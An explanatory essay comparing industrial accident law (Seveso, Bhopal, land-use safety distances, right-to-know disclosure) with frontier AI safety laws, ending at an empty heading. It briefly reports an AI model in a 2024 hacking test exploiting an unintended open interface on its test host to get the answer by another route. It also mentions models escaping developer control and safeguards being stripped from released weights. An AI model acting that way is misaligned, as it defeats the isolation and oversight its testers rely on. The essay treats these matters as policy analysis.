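# Local Industrial Accidents and Global AI Harms: Safety Distances, Public Rights, Insurance and Liability

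## Why industrial safety law depends on where an accident happens

Industrial safety law aims to prevent large accidents at sites handling dangerous substances, and to limit the damage when prevention fails. Its central concept is the major accident, meaning a large fire, explosion or toxic release that seriously endangers people or the environment. A major accident usually starts at a known address and does most of its harm nearby, and much of the law depends on that fact. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws on a newer hazard, the most capable AI models, whose failures could hurt people on a different continent from the company that trained them. These laws resemble the industrial ones in some ways, but it is still unclear how well the resemblance holds when nobody can say in advance who is in danger.

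### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976 a chemical reactor overheated at the ICMESA plant in Meda, north of Milan, after staff had shut it down for the weekend. A safety disc burst, and a cloud containing TCDD, the most toxic of the dioxins, drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. Nobody died in the following days, but about 200 people, most of them children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. Officials had tens of thousands of animals slaughtered to keep dioxin out of the food supply. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities what the cloud contained, and the first evacuation came sixteen days after the release. Officials used soil samples to map contaminated zones, moved about 700 people out of the worst one and restricted farming in the rest.

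The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive on major-accident hazards, known as the Seveso Directive. The current version, Seveso III, dates from 2012.

The accident at Bhopal, in central India, was far worse. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, and set off a violent reaction. The gas spread over crowded settlements beside the plant, which belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The first official count was 2,259 dead. The Indian government later put the figure at 5,295, and campaigners' estimates start at around 15,000. In a 2006 affidavit, the government reported more than 550,000 injuries. A federal judge in New York sent the victims' lawsuits to India's courts in 1986. The Indian government claimed more than $3 billion, and in 1989 the parties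 settled for $470 million. Divided equally among the officially recognised dead and injured, that would have been about $830 each. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused the government's request for more.

The United States Congress responded to Bhopal by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which set up local emergency planning committees and gave residents information about nearby chemicals. India passed a general environmental protection act the same year, and in 1991 it required companies handling hazardous substances to carry liability insurance. The European Union added land-use planning to the Seveso rules in 1996, and the preamble to that directive cites Bhopal as proof of the danger of having homes close to hazardous sites.

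### The safety report and its map

These laws share a pattern, which Seveso III illustrates. The operator of a site with large quantities of dangerous substances (an "upper-tier" site) writes its own safety report. The report describes the plant and the ways an accident could start, and estimates the consequences, with maps or similar descriptions of the area that would probably be affected. A public authority then examines the report, inspects the site and can shut it down.

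Regulators usually know less about a plant than the people who run it. A map of the area an accident could reach makes this less of a problem, because outsiders can use it without understanding the chemistry. A town planner who cannot judge a reactor's cooling system can still refuse permission for a school inside that area. Residents can see that they live within it, and ask for information and a hearing. An insurer can count the houses and limit what it might have to pay. All of them are working from the exposure, meaning the people, property or systems that a given failure could reach.

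Throughout the directive, duties depend on whether harm occurs inside or outside the site boundary. Operators and authorities must report an accident that puts six people inside the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for a day. The threshold for property damage is €2 million inside the site and €500,000 outside. Authorities normally have to prepare an external emergency plan for every upper-tier site, but they may waive this requirement. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022, they usually did so on the ground that the effects of an accident would stop at the site boundary or pose no risk to health or the environment.

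According to the same document, the regime covered 11,059 sites in 27 countries in 2022, about 43% of them upper-tier. Power generation and fuel storage were the most common activities. Over the four years, nine countries prohibited a total of 67 sites from operating because their safety measures were seriously deficient.

Its accident figures need more care. The conclusion gives an average of 22 major accidents a year, which matches the rate for all 87 events in the EU's accident database, including 25 near misses or other events. The 62 major accidents average between 15 and 16 a year. Even this could be an undercount, since reports typically reach the database six months to two years after the event, and only 6 of the 62 date from 2022. The text also gives 40 deaths, but those in the accompanying chart add up to 24.

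If the text is right, 39 of the 40 people who died were on site, as were 127 of the 155 injured. These figures fit the premise that harm stays close to its source, but they cover four years without a catastrophe. At Bhopal, most of the dead lived outside the plant. The European Commission also treats the low count as evidence that the directive works. That may well be true, but there is no comparison group to show how many accidents the same plants would have had without it.

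### What a safety framework is

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI industry's closest document to a safety report is the safety framework, in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of danger. In early frameworks, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer identified dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. It then explained how it would measure these capabilities and which extra safeguards it would need once a model crossed a threshold. *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample written for an imaginary developer by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

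A safety report covers one site, whereas a framework is a company-wide policy for all of a developer's frontier models, so the two are less alike than they first appear. A safety case is closer to a safety report, because it is a structured argument that one system is safe enough in one setting. Buhl and colleagues recount that safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had shaken confidence in fixed design rules. They concede that there is little empirical evidence for how well safety cases work, and that critics think such cases give false assurance.

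One sketch of a safety case for an AI model shows that the analogy with industrial safety reports fails when it comes to location. The sketch sets a safety target of less than a one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It supports this with evidence from capability tests and from outside experts who try to make the model misbehave. Where an industrial safety report would have a map, the sketch states that anyone with a free online account can use the model.

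### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Frameworks began as voluntary documents. In 2024 sixteen companies had promised to publish one, and four had done so. California then made them compulsory for the largest companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", according to the text in the legislation archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework.

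New York's version is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier text in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, which brought the law close to California's wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An Illinois law takes effect the same day, so only California's statute is in force in December 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law goes further than the other two because developers must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year.

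The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance by other means. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the safety chapter. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) commits each signatory to a framework that sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires, and when the company expects its models to pass the highest tier reached so far. The company sends an unredacted copy of the framework to the EU's AI Office.

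In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to describe California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. The first half of the Seveso system works in much the same way, but California's checks are weaker. SB 53 does not require officials to approve frameworks and gives the state no power to stop a model, whereas Seveso authorities closed 67 sites in four years. In November 2026 an expert report for the state recommended state-set standards, independent testing throughout a model's life and an emergency shutdown power, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law. None of these texts has a counterpart to the second half of the Seveso system, which involves planners, neighbours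 and insurers with their map.

### Catastrophe by numbers

All of these laws have to specify which harms are serious enough to count. The American laws use numbers, and the European law uses a description.

| | Status in December 2026 | Deaths and injuries | Money | Where place comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss; a fall in share value does not count | Not in the definition |
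| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Only in deciding which models the law covers |
| EU AI Act and Code | Act's duties apply since August 2025; Code voluntary | No figure | No figure | "Significant impact on the Union market" |

Illinois's definition is "virtually identical" to those in the other two states, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

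The California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk also require the harm to come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. They exclude harm from information that was already public.

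The thresholds are low by the standards of the AI risk literature. Buhl and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas fifty deaths is the scale of a bad industrial accident. Bhopal would have passed the threshold on the first night, and Seveso might have passed it, but only if chloracne counts as a serious injury.

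The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread "at scale across the value chain". Under the Code, a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the number of users, moves faster than anyone can respond, sets off further failures or is hard to reverse. The Code also lists four risks that signatories must always assess, the same four as in METR's sample.

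None of these definitions includes a location. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but this requirement determines whether the state has authority over a developer. It doesn't indicate whether a resident of Buffalo is in more danger than a resident of Jakarta. Seveso III defines a major accident as one that causes serious danger "inside or outside the establishment", a distinction that has no real equivalent for an AI model.

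### Four ways for harm to escape its bounds

Describing AI harms as "global" or "unbounded" conflates four separate properties, each of which stops a different tool of industrial safety law from working.

When an accident's victims are far from its source, a safety distance doesn't protect them, and a local emergency plan or town hall hearing helps them little. Compensation can still work. In 1986, a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream, in other countries. The source and path of the pollution were clear, and Sandoz paid compensation abroad.

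Harm can also be so diffuse that each victim loses too little to sue or take part in a contested hearing. Insurers cope well with many small, unrelated losses, but the state AI laws may not. If criminals used a model to steal $200 from each of ten million people, the total would be $2 billion, twice the California threshold, but it isn't clear that this would count as a "single incident", a phrase the statute does not define.

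Harm that strikes everywhere at once undermines both insurance and mutual aid. Insurers collect premiums from many people and expect to pay only a few of them in any year. They can't rely on that when losses are correlated, meaning that one cause hits many policyholders together. Mutual aid fails too, because a fire brigade can't help the next town when its own is burning. Such harm isn't always ruinous. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, and most were working again within two weeks.

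Finally, the harm may be too large for anyone to pay for. Liability law deters a company through the damages it would owe, but a company is judgment-proof when those damages exceed what it can pay, and further deaths then add nothing to its losses. Harm can be this large even when it is local. The Bhopal disaster came from one tank in one city, and it was obvious who was responsible, but the compensation still fell far short of the harm. Safety distances are good at preventing this sort of disaster, since many of the dead would have lived if their homes had been further from the plant.

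A harm's combination of features therefore matters more than what it is called. AI-assisted fraud is distant and diffuse, which makes it hard to sue over, but an insurer can price it. A pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with a model's help would be distant from the developer, would strike many countries within weeks, and could cost more than any company owns. It would probably not be diffuse, and many people would have reason to sue, but the company could not pay them.

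## Keeping people away from the hazard

Planners protect people from a hazardous site mainly by controlling building near it. The gap they keep between the site and homes, schools or roads is called the safety distance. Article 13 of Seveso III (*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2012) requires EU member states "to maintain appropriate safety distances" over the long term by controlling where new sites go, changes to existing sites and new building nearby. Planners must have technical advice about the risk when they make these decisions. The article gives no distances in metres and no method for calculating them, so countries have developed their own.

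### From an accident to a line on a map

The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out the calculation in detail. An analyst first lists the ways the site could release something dangerous, such as a tank splitting or a hose coming off a road tanker, and gives each a frequency. The typical figure for a pressure vessel bursting without warning is once per vessel in two million years.

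The analyst then models how far the heat, blast or gas would travel, which for gas depends heavily on the weather. The Irish method assumes typical daytime conditions with a wind of five metres per second for 80% of the time, and night-time conditions with a lighter wind for the rest. It uses wind directions from the nearest suitable weather station, so a house that is usually downwind of the plant has a higher calculated risk than one the same distance away on the other side.

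The next step is to turn heat, pressure or concentration into a chance of death, using what statisticians call a probit equation. For heat on people outdoors, the Irish regulator uses

Probit = −14.9 + 2.56 ln(I^1.33 × t)

where I is the heat in kilowatts per square metre and t is the exposure in seconds. A probit of 2.67 means that 1% of people die, and a probit of 5 means that half do. If people need 60 seconds to reach safety, 1% die at 8 kilowatts per square metre and 50% at about 16. Doubling the heat therefore makes the accident fifty times as deadly, which is why a few hundred metres can matter so much. Chlorine behaves in a similar way. The regulator's equation for it implies that half an hour at roughly 43 parts per million kills 1% of people, and that about three times that concentration kills half.

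Finally, the analyst multiplies each accident's frequency by the chance of death at each point on the map, adds up the results for all accidents, and joins the points of equal risk with lines called risk contours. Ireland draws them at 10, 1 and 0.1 chances of death per million per year, for an imaginary resident who never leaves the area and spends 90% of the time indoors. New plants face a stricter rule than old ones, and may not expose any member of the public to more than one chance in a million.

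### The British zones

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has advised planners on hazardous sites since 1972. It draws contours where the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose", rather than of dying, is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year. A dangerous dose causes severe distress to everyone exposed to it, sends some of them to hospital and kills about 1%. The outermost contour marks the consultation distance, within which the local planning authority must consult HSE about most proposals that would bring in more people.

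HSE sorts each proposal into one of four sensitivity levels by how many people it would attract and how hard they would be to protect or evacuate. It then looks up its advice in a matrix.

| Examples of proposals | Inner zone (above 10 per million) | Middle zone (10 to 1) | Outer zone (1 to 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small factory or office; one or two homes | No objection | No objection | No objection |
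| 3 to 30 homes, at no more than 40 per hectare | Advises against | No objection | No objection |
| More than 30 homes, or denser housing; smaller schools and care homes | Advises against | Advises against | No objection |
| Large schools and hospitals; outdoor venues for over 1,000 people | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

Size limits like these give developers a reason to split a large estate into several small applications, and the government advises planners in its guidance to watch for this practice. HSE also ignores the argument that other people already live closer to the plant.

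However, HSE cannot veto a project. A council can approve one against HSE's advice if the council gives notice first, and HSE asks ministers to step in only when it has exceptional concerns. HSE's calculations can also understate the risk, because they assume that the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, or overstate it, because they assume that the site holds the maximum quantity of chemicals it is allowed.

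### When nobody knows the frequency

The British and Irish methods are based on risk, so a very rare accident counts for less than a common one. A method based on consequences ignores frequency. The analyst picks a credible accident, works out how far away it could seriously hurt someone, and sets the boundary at that distance. According to *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning* (Carter, Hirst and colleagues, 2001), HSE specialists sometimes did this too. At a small gas depot where one tank accounts for most of the danger, they could base the zones solely on how far its fireball would reach.

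Italy combines the two approaches. *The Ministerial Decree of 9 May 2001 (Italian decree on LUP)* (Marrazzo, 2025) includes a table that plots four levels of harm against four classes of probability. In the area where an accident would be most lethal, planners can accept low-density housing if they expect the accident less than once in a million years. If they expect it more than once in a thousand years, they can't accept any building where people are normally present.

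Consequence-based methods can keep a lot of land empty because of an accident that never happens, and risk-based methods are reliable only if their estimates of accident frequency are. *European Experiences in Land-Use Planning for Seveso Establishments* describes a Swedish rule that officials should use the longest consequence distance if nobody can assess the probability. Carter and colleagues similarly suggest giving consequences more weight as the likelihood becomes less certain.

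Using the longest safety distance is sensible for a chlorine tank, because most of the country still lies outside it. It doesn't help with an AI model whose worst failures have no track record and could reach people anywhere, because that distance would cover the whole world.

### A worked example

A hypothetical plant has only one possible accident, a release expected once in 100,000 years, or a 10 in a million chance per year. The release is assumed to spread equally in all directions, and being indoors is assumed to make no difference.

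| Distance from the plant | Chance of death if the release happens | Risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 50% | 5 per million |
| 400 m | 10% | 1 per million |
| 800 m | 1% | 0.1 per million |

Under the Irish rules, ordinary housing would be acceptable at 200 metres, a small school only beyond 400 metres, and a large hospital only beyond 800 metres. The British method would be far stricter. The accident would give everyone within 800 metres at least a dangerous dose, so their chance of receiving one is 10 in a million, and HSE's inner contour would sit at 800 metres. HSE would advise against an estate of 30 houses at 700 metres, while the Irish regulator would not object. Real sites have many possible accidents and their contours are more spread out, but interpreting a contour's number still requires knowing which harm it refers to.

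The calculation so far has not included the number of people living nearby. That number affects societal risk, the risk that a single accident kills many people. The Irish regulator starts with an "expectation value", the accident's frequency in chances per million multiplied by the number of deaths. If 100 people live at 200 metres, 500 at 400 metres and 2,000 at 800 metres, the release would kill about 50, 50 and 20 of them respectively, or 120 in all. At a frequency of 10 chances per million, the expectation value is 10 × 120 = 1,200.

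The Health and Safety Authority always advises against a project if the value is above 10,000. This limit comes from a British judgement that an accident killing 50 people is intolerable if it happens more than once in 5,000 years (200 chances per million a year × 50 deaths = 10,000). Between 100 and 10,000, the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Above 450, the Authority also wants an FN curve, a graph of how often accidents would kill N people or more.

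If planners had kept the 500 people at 400 metres out of the area, the same release would kill 70 people instead of 120, without any change to the plant.

### The same sum without distance

The example can be written in general terms. If f is the frequency of the accident, L(x) the lethality at distance x and n(x) the number of people there, then

individual risk at x = f × L(x)

expectation value = f × the sum of n(x) × L(x) over all distances

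Some harms spread through a computer network or from one infected person to another. As a simplification, suppose that such a harm is equally lethal everywhere, so that L(x) becomes a constant, L. Individual risk is then f × L for everyone, and the expectation value is f × L × N, where N is the total number of people exposed. Neither depends on distance, so moving people elsewhere does not reduce the harm. The only ways to reduce it are to make it rarer, less severe, or able to reach fewer people.

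If an event with the same frequency, once in 100,000 years, killed 1% of the eight billion people on Earth, each person's risk would be 0.1 per million per year. That is the level at Ireland's outermost contour, where the regulator would not object to a small school. But the event would kill 80 million people, giving it an expectation value of 800 million, which is 80,000 times the upper limit. Reducing frequency alone would bring it below the limit only if it happened less than once in eight billion years, which no test could demonstrate. Regulators designed these limits for chemical plants and never meant them to apply at this scale, but the example shows that a risk that is negligible for each person can still be intolerable for the population as a whole.

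The AI safety-case sketch described earlier has a target of less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. For exactly 1,000 deaths, that is an expectation value of 100, the bottom of the range in which Ireland demands further efforts. But the sketch applies the same target to an event that kills ten million people, which would have to be 10,000 times rarer under Ireland's line.

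In reality, lethality varies from place to place. Malicious software hits computers that nobody has updated, and a new disease kills more people where hospitals are poor. Remoteness can also help for a while. New Zealand closed its border in 2020 and kept Covid-19 out for long periods. But these differences depend little on how far someone lives from the laboratory or company where the harm began.

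### Toulouse and West

Safety distances have often failed, even for hazards that weaken with distance. The AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse opened in 1924, and the city grew up around it. On 21 September 2001, ammonium nitrate in one of the plant's sheds detonated. *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant* (2013), by BARPI, the French environment ministry's accident-analysis bureau, reports that 31 people died, 10 of them outside the plant. The explosion damaged 25,550 homes, and insurers put the losses at €1.5 billion to €2.3 billion.

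The authorities had restricted new building around the plant since 1989, but much of the city was already there. Their planning also did not cover the kind of accident that happened. The operator, the inspectors and outside experts had all left a detonation out of their studies because they thought it unlikely. The Loss Prevention Bulletin points out that the shed held substandard nitrate with no Seveso classification, and the safety report did not cover it.

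Even if the study had considered the accident that happened, it might have set the safety boundary too close. BARPI reports that the blast pressure stayed above 140 millibars, the French threshold for lethal effects, out to between 280 and 350 metres. Yet people died at 380, 450 and 500 metres, some of them when buildings collapsed. The Irish regulator now warns against using its outdoor blast formula for people indoors, because the formula does not account for building collapse.

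France responded with a law in July 2003 that tried to deal with existing homes as well as new ones. *Gestion des risques liés aux installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement*, a report by the national audit court (Cour des comptes), calls the law's technological risk prevention plans a pilot scheme in Europe. The state can expropriate homes where the danger is greatest. In other areas, owners can require the authorities to buy their homes. Plans can also require safety work on existing homes.

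All this was slow and expensive. By January 2010, the authorities had approved 28 of the 421 plans needed for 670 plants, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 85329*, a deputy's question to the environment minister. Industry pays the full cost of reducing risks inside its plants, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The state, the operators and local authorities share the cost of buying homes.

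By December 2023 there were 378 approved plans covering 800 municipalities, according to *PPRT, les collectivités à l'heure du premier bilan* (2023) by AMARIS, an association of affected local authorities. Its figure of nine million people concerned seems to include everyone in those municipalities, many of whom live outside the danger zones. The government had not evaluated the plans in twenty years, so there was no official account of how much the money spent had improved safety. The association's own review, AMARIS (2024), lists the protection of residents in their homes among the plans' clear failures and concludes that the plans do more to control future building than to correct past mistakes. AMARIS's members have a financial interest because they pay part of the cost, but the audit court also calls the work unfinished.

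In 2015 Greece's highest administrative court revoked permits for two residential buildings in Thessaloniki because they stood in a high-risk zone that planners had overlooked. But *A Critical Review of the Implementation of the Seveso III Directive* (2025) points out that strictly applying the restrictions in such zones would block all development in a substantial part of the city.

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 13 and leaves land use mostly to local government. In West, a small town in Texas, a fire at a fertiliser depot detonated about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate on 17 April 2013. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The depot was surrounded by open country when it opened in the 1960s, but by 2013 a nursing home, an apartment block and several schools were close enough for the blast to wreck them. The schools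 were empty because the explosion happened just before eight in the evening.

American regulators tightened the federal rules on chemical accidents in 2024. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), from the Environmental Protection Agency, proposes to withdraw or change several of the new requirements, including some on siting. The agency estimates that the whole package would save about $240 million a year. It also argues that some of the rules impose burdens without specific data to show that they prevent accidents, but such data will always be hard to find for accidents this rare.

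### What limits exposure to an AI model

Frontier developers can't use safety distances, but they can limit who uses a model and what it can connect to. How much this helps depends on the harm. Suppose a developer lets only 50 companies use a new model. If the danger is bad medical advice, only those companies and their customers are exposed. If the danger is a pathogen, one malicious user among the 50 could still expose everybody. The restriction only makes that less likely, so in the terms of the worked example it reduces f but not N.

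**Staged release** means giving access to a few people first and to more later. This gives defenders time to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have the same tool, though the time may be short. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019 because it feared misuse. In August, before the largest version was out, two researchers at Brown University published a copy they had trained themselves. A developer can't take a model back after releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers and train it further to remove its safeguards.

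**Vetting users** fails when one approved person passes the model on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Developers have more control if they keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, because they can monitor and close accounts. But customers can lie about who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Such copying reproduces some of a model's abilities without anyone stealing the weights.

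The closest thing to a fence is an **isolated test environment**, a set of computers cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. It limits what a model can reach during testing, as long as the isolation has no gaps. In 2024 OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control interface that the testers had not meant to leave open on the machine hosting the test, and used it to get the answer another way. It did no harm. Isolation also stops protecting the public once the developer releases the model.

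**Regional blocking** seems most like a safety distance, but it restricts where the users are, and the victims may be somewhere else. A country that blocks a chatbot can protect its residents from the chatbot's bad advice, but not from a criminal abroad who uses the same model to attack their hospitals. Users inside the country can often get around the block through a reseller or a virtual private network, which hides their location.

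Theft of the weights would defeat all four measures. HSE can base its zones on the quantity of chlorine a site may hold because chlorine can't be copied. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice, and there may soon be many more copies in unknown places.

### Disputes over data centres

Many people living near the data centres that run AI models objected to them in 2025 and 2026. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a large complex called Project Blue, after residents protested about the water and electricity it would use. In Memphis, Tennessee, the dispute was about air pollution from the gas turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought in to power its Colossus data centre, near neighbourhoods where the air was already polluted. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025,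 while opponents said the company had been running as many as 35 without a permit.

Noise was among the complaints in northern Virginia, where in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning for a huge data-centre development beside the Manassas battlefield because the county had not given proper public notice. Companies noticed the opposition, and in January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise local bills, and to replenish more water than they used.

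Planning law is well suited to complaints about noise and exhaust fumes from data centres, because both weaken with distance and planners could draw contours for them. Data centres can also have conventional industrial accidents. The Cour des comptes mentions data centres and battery storage among the emerging risks that France's industrial accident investigators have examined.

Planners can't keep people away from the hazard of the model itself. Rejecting Project Blue would not have protected anyone in Tucson from an AI-designed pathogen, because the company could have trained the same model in another state. A model can also run in many data centres at once, so the danger isn't confined to one building. And planning law generally lets a council consider a building's effects on its surroundings, but not what the software inside might do to people on another continent.

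A national ban on new data centres could affect AI models by limiting the computing power available to train and run them. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium in December 2025, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction until national AI safeguards were in place. Halting construction would slow the whole industry, at least within the United States, and the effect would not depend on where the data centres were planned.

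## Public information duties and who receives the information

People who already live beside a hazardous plant are safer if they know what it holds and what to do when something escapes. A right to know is the public's legal right to information about hazards that could affect them. In the United States it dates mainly from the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, and Seveso III contains a European version. Frontier AI developers now have to publish information about danger too, but nobody can list the people who need to read it.

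### What a plant's neighbours can find out

The 1986 Act relies on local emergency planning committees, whose members include officials, firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and plant operators. Each committee writes an emergency plan for its district and reviews it every year. Plants that store hazardous chemicals above a threshold send an annual inventory to the committee, the state and the local fire department. If a plant releases more than a set amount of a listed substance, it must notify the committee and the state immediately, even if nobody was hurt, and follow up in writing. Residents can ask to see the plans, the inventories and the follow-up reports.

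All this depends on a working committee. In a 2023 survey that EPA cites, 2,554 committees were active and about 1,236, a third of the total, were inactive or of unknown status. Correct paperwork can also fail to reach the people who need it. In its inventory for 2012, the fertiliser depot in West, Texas, reported holding up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the firefighters who went there in April 2013 had too little training and information to recognise that the ammonium nitrate might detonate.

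The Act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that industrial plants release into air, water and land or send elsewhere as waste. A plant with at least ten full-time employees generally reports every year if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Most of these releases are routine pollution, not accidents. But most research on whether disclosure works is about this inventory, because it has provided comparable figures for thousands of plants every year since 1989.

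A separate scheme, the Risk Management Program, covers accidents. Congress added it to the Clean Air Act in 1990, and it applies to about 11,500 facilities, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on its latest proposal. Each operator has to work out a worst case. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest vessel empties within ten minutes, in the calm weather that disperses gas most slowly, and that any safeguard needing a person or a power supply fails. The operator then calculates how far the gas would travel before it became too dilute to do most people serious lasting harm in an hour, and counts the residents within that distance in every direction. Wind would carry a real cloud in one direction, so the count is far higher than the likely number of casualties. The count also does not reflect how rarely such accidents happen.

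Article 14 of Seveso III gives residents more information without a request than they get in the United States, where they usually have to know enough to ask. Some facts about every site must be permanently available online, such as the hazards of its substances, how the public will be warned of an accident and the date of the last inspection. Around upper-tier sites, schools, hospitals and everyone a major accident is likely to affect must receive safety instructions at least every five years without asking for them. Members of the public can also request the full safety report. If the authorities withhold parts of it for security or commercial reasons, they must still release a version that describes the main hazards and their possible effects.

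### Does disclosure reduce harm?

The most direct benefit of public information is that people know what to do in an accident. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* (2026), from the campaign group Earthjustice, counts 113 deaths in accidents at Risk Management Program facilities since 2004, and 764,019 people who had to evacuate or shelter indoors. That is nearly 7,000 people evacuating or sheltering for each death, so the information most neighbours need is mundane, such as whether to leave home or stay in and close the windows. EPA cites a 2025 review of studies in which teaching people about an emergency beforehand improved their knowledge and their intention to act. Whether they would act on that intention in a real accident is harder to study.

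Disclosure can also put pressure on the company. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied EPA's release of the first inventory data in June 1989. It used an event study, which compares a share price's movement on the day of some news with the movement expected given the rest of the market. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Newspaper and magazine journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. Economists later found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

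The evidence from house prices is mixed. In Massachusetts, neither the first inventory data nor later falls in reported releases had a significant effect on prices. Two newer studies found effects, but only close to the plants. In *Do environmental right-to-know laws affect markets?*, Mastromonaco (2015) used a 2001 rule that made many more plants report their lead. These plants were already there, so a change in nearby prices would reflect the new information rather than new pollution. He compared price trends around them with trends elsewhere and found that a plant's appearance in the inventory lowered prices by up to 11% within about a mile.

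The other study, *Toxic Assets* (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland 2024), used national sales data from the property website Zillow. EPA extended the inventory to several heavily polluting industries in 1998, and Moulton and colleagues date those industries' first figures to 2000. News coverage of those figures lowered property prices only within half a mile of plants that reported more than 100 tons.

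When house prices fall, the seller bears the loss and the buyer pays less to live beside the plant, but the air is no cleaner. The fall in prices makes people safer only if owners who have lost money, or fear losing it, get the plant or the council to act. The two studies do establish that ordinary people noticed the information and acted on it, provided they had a lot at stake and lived very near.

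### The dispute over reported cuts

Reported toxic releases in the United States fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, and many officials credited the Toxics Release Inventory. But companies supply the figures themselves, and reported releases can fall without cleaner production if a plant makes less or changes how it estimates its emissions.

In *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, Natan and Miller (1998) surveyed plants by telephone about the reasons for their reductions. Changes in production levels and in how the plants operated accounted for some of them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) made a more independent check by comparing the reports with readings from EPA air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers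 against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural data sets where 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Figures that people have guessed or invented often break this pattern.

Even a real reduction may have a cause other than disclosure. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui linked the inventory to census data on individual oil refineries and used differences between states' rules to separate the effect of disclosure from that of regulation. Her results suggest that part of the reduction was a side effect of conventional limits on other pollutants.

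Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters investigated a hot spot of cancer-causing air that the inventory data showed in Portland, and found that it did not exist. The figures were public on EPA's website, but apparently nobody had checked them.

The inventory is still useful despite these problems. The investors Hamilton studied reacted to its numbers because they were new and could be compared across companies, and inaccurate numbers can be both. But disclosure also needs measurements the company doesn't control, like the air monitor readings. The evidence is also about routine pollution. It is weaker support for disclosing accident hazards, because a year without an accident could be due to either safe operation or luck.

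### Openness and security

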